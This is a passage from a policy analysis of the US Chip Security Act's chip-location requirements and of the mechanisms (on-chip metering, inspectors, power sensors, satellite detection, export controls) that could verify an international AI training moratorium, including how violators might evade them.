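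| Reports to BIS | Mandatory when a licence holder has credible information of diversion or tampering | Mandatory when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then annually for three |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may | Commerce may |

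The longer deadlines matter because the requirement applies when a chip is exported or transferred. If the act became law at the end of December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by late June 2027 under the original timetable and by the end of 2027 under the later ones. If Nvidia's annual output stayed at the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects for 2026, and 28% went abroad, about 3.2 million could leave the United States during the extra six months, enough for about 110 of the example clusters.

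Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Commerce would have two years to study them and up to two more to require them, so they might not be mandatory until the end of 2030. Rehman worries that AI will advance too quickly for this schedule, but points out that the deadlines are maximums and wants the public to press Commerce to move faster.

Some critics of the 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. That is true of new hardware, but Petrie thinks Nvidia's chips already contain the key that location checks need, Transformer reports. In one IAPS estimate, deployment could take as little as six months. The June amendment also cannot be read as requiring hardware changes for location checks. Most of the time it adds is for government procedure, with a report to Congress due after 210 days, proposed rules after 270 and the final rule after a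 year.

The wider choice of mechanisms helps data centres without an internet connection. Trade associations had complained that these sites could not respond to a landmark server, and the sites could now use an audit instead. But the March and June texts require only "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

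Attestations by companies are weaker still if nobody checks them. Under the June text, a company headquartered in the United States could confirm that all its chips abroad were accounted for, provided it kept continuous control of them and Commerce was satisfied with its certification. This may be reasonable for a large American cloud company with a reputation to protect, but it brings back some of the self-reporting that Brookings considered inadequate for a moratorium.

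Commerce could still set strict rules where they matter most, because the June text lets it require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. For example, it could require timed signals in Malaysia and accept audits in Ireland. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, told Eastland's readers to think of it as tagging every chip that leaves the country. Tagging every chip would be the strictest way to carry out the later texts, which do not guarantee it.

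The later versions also cover a narrower kind of violation. The May 2025 text would have required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was anywhere other than its approved location. The June amendment targets illegal diversion to destinations of concern, which it defines as countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce names. A mechanism could therefore satisfy the June text without detecting that an owner had secretly moved a chip from Malaysia to Indonesia.

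The March substitute was stricter in one respect. Under the original duty, a company that never looked for diversion would rarely have credible information to report. The substitute required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. BIS would therefore have learned of a chip that stopped responding, even if nobody knew why. Huizenga's June text made this reporting duty optional, which could remove one of the main benefits of location checks.

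The removal of a study on "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, has attracted less attention but is the change most relevant to a moratorium. The introduced bill ordered Commerce to conduct this study. By June 2026 the bill no longer included it or the study on altering smuggled chips. Commerce could still examine workloads under a general clause covering any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, but Congress would no longer require it to.

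### Kill switches and backdoors

A clause in Huizenga's June text bars reading the act as an order to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofencing mechanism would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause was not in the May 2025 bill, but it appears in a draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, which the U.S. House of Representatives published as *Chip Security Act* (2025).

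The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics by a group that campaigns for the bill, quotes the clause as evidence that the act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. The quotations match the July 2025 draft, but they do not support so strong a claim. The clause bars reading the act as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, but Commerce could still try to require one under another law. The June version expressly preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The clause also does not mention backdoors, though it covers requirements that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

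Sponsors who wanted a unanimous vote had good reason to include the clause ruling out kill switches and geofencing. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, which supports the act, reports that earlier proposals for both met strong resistance from industry and either stalled or lost most of their effect.

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. According to Transformer, the American tracking bill probably contributed to their concern. Nvidia replied in August that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued against adding any. It distinguished hidden hardware controls from software that the customer runs, saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Nvidia could therefore find a location check acceptable if it ran as software under the customer's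 control.

Supporters of the act make the same distinction. The signature in a timed check does not reveal the owner's data, and the landmark cannot turn the chip off. This is a good answer to the claim that location checks are kill switches. It is less likely to persuade Chinese officials, who cannot easily confirm that the software does nothing else. They could also point out that Foster originally wanted chips that would not start without American permission, and that the first Senate bill required a study of altering chips after sale.

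The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues more generally that location verification would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that depend on these chips, including those of US allies. The Action Fund responds that the checks would use attestation features already on the chips and run separately from customers' work. That reduces the added risk, but any new software that answers outside messages could contain a flaw. The later texts at least require Commerce to assess new vulnerabilities before it mandates stronger mechanisms.

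Some critics compare the act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read users' messages. The government abandoned it after a public outcry. A timed location check differs from the Clipper Chip because it gives nobody access to what the chip is processing.

The Action Fund is less convincing on surveillance. It says location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But both the May 2025 and June 2026 texts let Commerce itself verify where exported chips are and keep a record of each chip's location and user. Commerce might never use these powers, and the record would not reveal what the chips were computing. Still, a foreign customer could reasonably expect the US government to be able to learn where its chips are. These powers are also among the act's most useful provisions for anyone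 hoping to build a chip registry.

### Feasibility, cost and foreign customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, saying its requirements were new, untested and potentially infeasible. In July 2025, it had joined TechNet and other trade groups in a letter asking the House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" requirements and to order a full technical review first.

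Foster says that Nvidia was much more positive in private. According to Infobae's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, he asked Nvidia representatives in technical discussions whether the company could comply, and they told him that of course it could. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The account is weak evidence by itself because Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the conversation was private.

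Nvidia's own actions are better evidence of whether location verification can work. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, which can locate chips for US government audits. Nvidia would be unlikely to impose this software on its customers if it thought the method could not work. The requirement covers only "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips, so it does not prove that the system would work everywhere, but it weakens the case for waiting for more study. The Action Fund argues that the trade groups were opposing deployment while using the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology.

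Supporters have sometimes promised too much as well. The Action Fund claims that timed signals can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). To establish that distance as a physical bound, a landmark would have to receive a reply within 0.8 ms, including the time to sign it. This is possible with a nearby landmark and a very direct connection, but at most sites the verifier would have to rely on calibrated estimates, which an owner can manipulate more easily. The act is mainly meant to show that a chip in Malaysia, for example, is not in China, which does not require an 80 km bound.

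The direct cost looks small. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This also accounts for the high range that Avellar and Grunewald give for the landmark network. The upper figure is about 0.5% of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from selling less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. Companies would also pay for other things, such as audits and investigations of chips that failed a check, and trade groups could reasonably ask Commerce to estimate these costs before it chooses a mechanism.

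Losing foreign customers could cost far more. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive, and opponents fear that buyers who distrust tracked chips will turn to Huawei. The sponsors argue that tracking would instead help exports, because if the government could confirm where chips were, it could approve larger and faster exports to friendly countries that it now treats as smuggling risks. The bill as introduced lists this among its aims, and the June amendment would have Commerce recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

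For now the sponsors have the better case, because large buyers have few alternatives. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and China wants to keep most of it for domestic use. Buyers could have more alternatives within a few years. The June amendment allows for this with a waiver, which Commerce could use if the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and its other powers had not solved the problem. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

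Nvidia also disputes that the problem is serious enough to need a law. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that known diversion was insignificant compared with the capacity China already had. That claim covers only known diversion, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips, most of them probably undetected, supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

It is harder for supporters to say who would act on the information. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raises the question of whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. The Megaspeed case suggests that they cannot. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that Commerce agents spent months investigating the company before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted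 the agents. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, until 23 November 2026. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Officials might have started the investigation sooner with better location data, but the data would not have ensured that they finished it.

### Chips rented from abroad

A company can train a model on chips it does not possess. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 29,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur for 100 days and completes a 10^26 FLOP training run. The chips pass every location check, because they are where their owner declared them and respond to the landmark in Singapore on time. The developer then only has to bring home the model's weights, which for a 70-billion-parameter model would fit on a portable drive.

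On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this kind of remote access. Eastland describes it as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies from using clusters large enough to train advanced models. The rule therefore regulates who uses the chips, which no timing measurement can establish. The AI Overwatch Act would add remote-access restrictions to the statute, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. It would also block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months.

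The rule depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. A Chinese developer could rent through a shell company in Singapore, much as smugglers use shell companies to buy hardware. A cloud company would more easily notice a customer renting thousands of chips for months than one renting a few hundred, so the rule should work best against large runs. But a developer could split its order among several providers, each of which would see only part of the run.

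This rule is closer to what a moratorium needs than a location check is, because it concerns access to training clusters. It also addresses part of Belrose's objection that a laboratory in a country with a ban could rent hardware elsewhere. But it restricts only customers connected to China. A moratorium would have to apply a similar rule to every customer, including American ones, and cloud companies would need a way to find out how much computation each run had used.

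### What the act would offer a moratorium

The Chip Security Act would leave out most of the chips that a moratorium has to cover. The June amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States, where about 72% of AI computing power has ended up since 2022. At the end of 2025 that was roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 500 of the example clusters. An American company could train a model of any size in the United States without coming under the act. The act also does not cover chips that Huawei makes in China, or graphics cards such as the RTX 5090 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

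Its mechanisms are designed to detect illegal diversion, so they would not flag chips that reach a rival legally. As of May 2026, Commerce had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it halted its H200 shipments. If all the approved chips had shipped, and each was about as fast as an H100, they could have filled about 30 example clusters in China.

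The act would provide no way to measure how much training a chip had done or to stop it at a limit. If a location check revealed a diverted cluster, the US government could block further sales to the owner and prosecute anyone within its reach, but the chips would keep running.

The most useful thing the act could produce is a registry of exported chips, though it would be incomplete. Rehman wants Congress to require Commerce to keep this registry because treaty verifiers could use it later. The original bill covered only holders of export licences, but the June text would let Commerce demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding an exported chip. Commerce could therefore ask TSMC for factory records, even though the amendment exempts companies that only manufacture chips from its security requirements. The power also seems to cover chips already abroad,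 which the new mechanisms might miss.

Other members of a treaty would not be satisfied with a record held only by the US government. They would want to check it themselves and to have the same information about chips in the United States. The act would still give companies and officials practice in using attestation and landmarks and in handling failed checks, which would shorten the preparations if governments later agreed to share the results.

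Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he will introduce a stricter bill covering the other half of his original plan. It would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it connects. The new Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and Foster says the Nvidia scandal has increased his colleagues' support for chip controls. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would not prevent Congress from passing such a law, because the clause governs only how to read that Act.

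A licensing law could give the United States a way to stop some chips during a moratorium, which location checks cannot do. Industry would probably oppose it more strongly than the current act, and Nvidia could no longer be assured that nobody wants a kill switch. Much would also depend on details Foster has not yet settled in a bill, especially whether American data centres would need licences too and whether other governments would have a say in issuing them.

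## Verifying a training moratorium with these mechanisms

No single mechanism could verify a moratorium, so some groups have combined several mechanisms into complete plans. The plans generally count chips, check what known data centres are doing and look for hidden ones. They differ mainly in how much they rely on the chip itself.

### What the plans put on the chip

The "Compute Pause Button" from Al Ramiah and colleagues relies most on the chip itself. FLOP caps, offline licences and limits on cluster size would stop a banned run directly. The plan also includes model locking, where chips encrypt a model's weights during training so nobody can run the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. This would make a stolen copy useless, but the developer could still run the model on its own chips. The plan's measures outside the chip are registries, identity checks on cloud customers,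 export controls and limits on chip production.

Scher and Thiergart start with inspectors because they expect most verification technology to need years of research, and they argue that physical access can often replace it. They also think engineers could design and test one kind of guarantee processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, which is faster than Petrie and Aarne expect.

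A 2025 draft treaty by MIRI researchers would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. It is the only one of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that would do so. Article VII of the treaty gives inspectors continuous access to those sites. Inspectors could use on-chip mechanisms alongside cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If these tools could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

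Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out the most systematic plan, in a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review. They break verification into four questions:

- Did the owner really do the work it declared?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
- Are there undeclared data centres, or large scattered groups of undeclared chips?

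Good answers to three of the questions are of little use if the fourth answer is weak, because a cheater would exploit the weak one. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to answer all four questions by itself.

| Layer | Where it works | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features | On the chip | The chip logs and signs its activity | Owners may have to replace insecure chips |
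| Network taps | Beside the chip | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Beside the chip | Meters measure power and other signals, and the verifier compares them with declared work | The measurements leave a margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Among staff | Employees report violations in confidence | A cheat may involve only a few loyal people |
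| Interviews | Among staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Outside the agreement | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Only one of the six layers is on the chip. Baker and colleagues expect it to give the most exact account of what a chip did, but they consider its security problems the hardest because the same chip does the work and checks it. Replacing 4 million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and simpler taps are more practical for existing chips because owners can add them later. But a tap cannot read encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key, so encrypting the links between chips could make taps useless.

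The verification layers that rely on staff need no new hardware, and a large project has many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If 50 people knew about a banned run and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With ten people, it would be 18%. A government would also lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems could reduce the number of people a project needs.

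Koopmanschap and Barten mainly offer a way to test plans. They ask whether a plan would stop known chips from being used to break the rules, bring every new chip under control, and find existing chips that owners have hidden. They conclude that the proposals concentrate on known chips, although finding hidden ones is the task most likely to fail as banned training runs get smaller. On-chip mechanisms mostly help with chips the verifier already knows about.

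### Which mechanisms are ready

In April 2026 Ansari rated the technical readiness of 20 mechanisms. Some appear more than once in the table because a simple version is ready long before a secure one.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records; workload classification where owners cooperate; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on companies' reports; monitoring of chip factories |
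| Near-term (engineering, but no basic research) | Workload classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; timed location checks; chip registries; attestation with existing commercial features; external limits on cluster size |
| Requires research and development | On-chip FLOP metering; proof of training; trusted execution environments secure enough for a treaty; guarantee processors; off-switches; remote disablement; licences that hardware enforces |
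| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties; limits on networking inside the chip |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. This is true of on-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches. But Ansari also counts physical inspection and control of the chip supply chain among a treaty's core needs, and rates inspection as deployable now. On these ratings, a treaty could not yet rely on chips to verify compliance, but it would not necessarily have to wait until it could. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

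Ansari cites a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy, for a total of five and a half to eight years. As Ansari uses it, the estimate assumes that leading chip companies do the development, so the period begins when they commit to the work, not when governments sign a treaty. If they started in January 2027, the mechanisms would be deployed widely enough sometime between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

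The mechanisms could also be "sufficiently widespread" without being on every chip. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold each year, then after four years of selling chips with the mechanisms, older chips would make up less than 3% of all the computing power ever sold, but a cheat could still build a cluster from them.

Ansari worries that the opportunity to require new chip features may pass before the chips are ready. Governments can require these features because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, that leverage weakens by about 2032 at the earliest and 2036 at the latest. These dates are illustrative, but they leave little time for delay. A moratorium that began in the next few years would have to rely on inspectors, sensors and closed sites at first, with on-chip mechanisms arriving later, if at all.

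### How the limit changes detection

The proposals differ a thousandfold in the size of training run they would ban. The table uses the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected and assumes, as before, that H100s run for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. It also assumes about 1 kW of power per chip, which includes the chip's own 700 watts and the power used by other equipment.

| Limit on one run | Proposed by | H100s needed | Power | Visible from above |
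|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Two of the eight proposals | 290,000 | 290 MW | Very large cooling plant |
| 10^26 FLOP | None of the eight | 29,000 | 29 MW | Cooling towers on a fairly small building |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 10^24 FLOP | The draft treaty | 290 | 0.29 MW | Little or nothing |

A data centre stands out in satellite images mainly because of its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have them. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

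A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer supports this pattern. His classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. But if the detection limit is roughly 10 MW, the example run could go undetected, because it would draw only about 8 MW if spread over a year.

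Electricity records can help find data centres if the utility cooperates, because a data centre uses nearly the same power day and night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is few enough to investigate individually. Some smelters, cryptocurrency mines and hospital campuses would also need checking, since their demand can look similar. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses have similar demand. An owner could also stay out of the records by generating its own power.

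Watching internet traffic from outside is less useful because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre, and the owner can disconnect the site once the training data is there. Seismic sensors might confirm that machinery is running in an underground site, but only if someone already suspects the site and places sensors nearby.

These methods work best on owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could confidently rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their rough upper bound is about a million chips, because that many may have no traceable owner. That is 34 times the size of the example cluster, so the bound is not very reassuring until a better count lowers it.

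A lower compute limit also makes declared data centres harder to check. In a registry of 1 million chips, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would cut the share of chip time that a verifier could leave unexplained from 2.9% to 0.029%, the equivalent of 290 chips. That share is probably too small for power meters to measure. The verifier would also need about 10,300 random checks, up from 102, for a 95% chance of finding one of the chips used in a prohibited run. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for thousands of chips running for months, so their plan does not cover a run on 290 chips.

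The draft treaty deals with this by monitoring groups as small as 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach its training limit of 10^24 FLOP. That threshold is sensible given the limit, but it would bring many universities and small companies under supervision.

A moratorium that started with a limit of 10^26 operations would have to lower it as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to reach 10^24 in a little over four years, around the time new on-chip mechanisms were becoming common. Baker and colleagues think that no regime could hold back a given level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to build defences, and suggest that restricting costly algorithm experiments could gain more. However, small experiments would be even easier to hide than training runs.

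### Training across distant sites

A developer could also keep each site below 10 MW by splitting a run among several sites. Thirty sites with just under 1,000 H100s each would have enough chips for the example run, and each would look like a hotel from above.

DeepMind's 2025 work on reducing bandwidth has made the slow links between sites less of an obstacle to training a model across them. According to Ansari, the sites training a model called INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, an example of how a developer could hide the regular traffic that monitors look for.

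The known examples are still small. If a start-up's 10-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, the training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the example run. According to research that Ansari cites, it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models. On this evidence, they pose only a modest threat to a ban at 10^26 FLOP but a serious one to a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which is only about 17 times the compute of the start-up's run.

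Splitting a run also gives investigators more sites to find, each of which needs a building, a power supply and people to maintain it. If each of thirty sites had an independent 3% chance of discovery during the run, investigators would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one. Chip tracking also works regardless of the distance between sites.

### A domestic ban on known companies

A moratorium is easiest to verify when a government bans large training runs by companies in its own territory. The government knows who most of these companies are, and it can demand records, protect whistleblowers and send inspectors with a court order. A company trying to hide 29,000 chips would have to deceive its staff, its auditors, its electricity supplier and often a separate cloud company.

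The law still relies largely on the self-reporting that Brookings considered inadequate. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but according to Ansari neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on the totals companies report. Cloud companies could provide such a check fairly soon, since they already record chip-hours for billing.

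A customer could still hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller jobs or dividing it among cloud companies. RAND researchers calculated that the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the language model BLOOM could in theory be hidden as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP. If each cloud company reported only customers who passed 10^25 FLOP, a developer could complete a 10^26 FLOP run without being reported by using eleven companies. Lowering the reporting threshold to 10^24 FLOP would force it to use more than a hundred. Regulators could also combine reports from different companies, if identity checks were good enough to link a developer to its shell companies.

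On-chip mechanisms would be useful here but not essential. A signed meter would give the regulator a total that did not depend on the company's software. It would also cover companies that own their chips and have no cloud provider to report on them. Fairly ordinary security might be enough against companies.

Switching off a whole site is also simple, because a court can order it and the police can enforce the order. A national ban of this kind looks enforceable at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with present methods. The main gap is that developers could rent chips abroad.

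### An agreement between states that admit inspectors

If the United States and China agreed to a training ban and let inspectors in, each would have to assume that the other government might help its companies cheat. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and seal servers within the first months. They could attach power sensors later, as manufacturers produced them.

Verifying that a data centre is off is much easier than verifying what it computes. A data centre that has been shut down uses almost no power, and an inspector can disconnect the supply. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for declared chips. It could begin without new technology, but owners would lose every permitted use of those chips, including running models for their customers.

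A partial shutdown would cost less. If power sensors left 5% of activity unexplained across 1 million chips, 5 million chip-days would be unexplained over 100 days, and the example run needs 2.9 million. Switching off half the chips would reduce the unexplained total to 2.5 million, too little for one run in that period. Better sensors would let more chips stay on.

On-chip mechanisms could add most here, by letting honest owners keep more chips running with fewer inspectors on site and less exposure of their secrets. The reduction in inspectors could be large, since putting ten at every data centre above 10 MW would take between 3,350 and 13,250 people on the 2023 estimate, although many of those sites contain few AI chips and companies have built more sites since. Governments are also more likely to accept a moratorium, and to stay in it, if it doesn't require them to close valuable data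 centres.

On-chip mechanisms would be less effective against chips hidden before the agreement, most of which would lack the new features. The danger should decline as those chips wear out, provided inspectors track every new chip from the factory. The risk would be highest in the first years, when verification would depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and a careful initial count of chips.

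### A state that refuses

A state that stays outside the agreement has no duty to declare its chips or explain how it uses them. Other governments can still observe its large data centres by satellite without its permission. Surveillance aircraft give sharper images, but the state can close its airspace to them. Outside observers could not reliably tell training from other work, so other governments would have to judge the state by what its data centres could do. A site drawing 300 MW could hold about 300,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in ten days.

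Location checks and usage records would add almost nothing, because the state could disconnect its chips. Licences could help with imported chips, but only if they were very short. If the state had a million chips with 90-day licences, the chips could still do enough computation for 31 training runs of 10^26 FLOP after foreign governments stopped renewing the licences. Preventing even one run would require licences that lasted less than three days, and a power cut or a delayed delivery would then almost immediately stop honest owners from using their chips.

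Controlling supplies is more promising. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments that control those companies can restrict what a refusing state buys, but they cannot remove the chips it already has or stop its own factories. If the state were China, those factories could produce enough Huawei chips for about 30 example clusters a year.

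Inspection, network taps and orderly shutdown all require the consent of the state involved, so a moratorium could slow a determined state outside it but could not verify that the state was refraining from the banned training. Other governments would still know that the state had refused to join and roughly how much computing power it had, and could decide whether to continue the moratorium without it.

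### What happens after detection

Detection prevents a banned training run only if other governments can act before the run finishes, but there is little research on how they should respond. Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but not responses, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the choice of proportionate penalties to future work.

Warning time depends heavily on how many chips the violator has. If investigators found the 29,000-chip run on day 30 and spent another month confirming it, governments would have 40 days left to stop it. With 290,000 chips, the run would finish in ten days, before investigators could confirm it. For sites that large, a useful warning has to come during construction.

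Withdrawal creates a harder problem. A country might keep a million declared chips for inference, pass every inspection, and then expel the inspectors. At the same utilisation, those chips could do 10^26 FLOP in three days and 10^27 in a month. Real runs on that many chips would be less efficient, and developers would need time for experiments and for training after the main run. Even so, an agreement that left large inference fleets running would give its members little warning before a withdrawing country trained a large model. A treaty could require 90 days' notice of withdrawal, but it would need physical limits to slow a member that ignored the rule. Storing unused chips in a neutral country would help, as would slow links between groups of chips if replacing the cables took months.

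Investigators will often have ambiguous evidence, such as a group of broken sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then escalating to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the suspect cluster and finally partial penalties. The pause is particularly useful because it stops any hidden training run while the dispute continues, and an honest owner loses only some operating time.

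Other states' responses to a serious violation can include sanctions, export controls, withdrawing shared benefits, resuming banned work themselves, and cyber or military attacks. Ideally, the threat of these responses would be enough to deter violations. But few governments would believe a threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state, and resuming banned work would end the moratorium. Export controls would hurt the violator's future projects but would not stop a training run on chips it already owned.

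The timing also determines how severe a penalty has to be. Let *p* be the chance of detection. If governments always stopped a run that they detected, cheating would be a bad bet whenever:

penalty > gain × (1 − p) ÷ p

If they detected the run but could not stop it, the cheat would keep the gain either way, and the condition would be:

penalty > gain ÷ p

If detection would stop the training run, a 95% chance of detection and a penalty of just over 5% of the expected gain would be enough to deter cheating. If the run would finish anyway, the penalty would have to be slightly more than the entire gain, or twenty times as large. Governments do not calculate this precisely, and one that expected a decisive military advantage might ignore any plausible sanction. But the comparison suggests that detecting a run earlier can matter more than slightly raising the chance of detecting it.

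### The best case for each side

Supporters of a moratorium can argue that critics have set the standard too high, because a verifier only has to make a cheat expect to fail, not find every chip. A 10^26 FLOP run gives the verifier several independent chances to detect it, since the cheat must obtain thousands of chips, power them for months and keep everyone involved quiet. Baker argued in 2023 that, with some preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than problems that nuclear arms control had already managed. Where evidence about a declared site is poor, inspectors can have the site switched off. A shutdown requires no new chip, so the slow progress of on-chip mechanisms would make a moratorium more expensive and intrusive but not impossible. On this view, Brookings' claim that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" is wrong for large runs.

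Critics can reply that this answer assumes the cooperation they doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten call their regime technically sufficient, but they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty barriers, and do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A government that would let foreign inspectors switch off its data centres has already accepted most of what makes a moratorium hard. Verification would also get harder over time. A ban at 10^26 FLOP may be verifiable, but enforcing one at 10^24 would require finding 290 chips that fit in three shipping containers, and better algorithms would keep pushing the limit down. Milton Mueller, whose argument Ansari considers the strongest sceptical position, says that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of all computers. That overstates the difficulty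 today, because large runs still need thousands of specialised chips, but it would become more accurate the longer a moratorium lasted.
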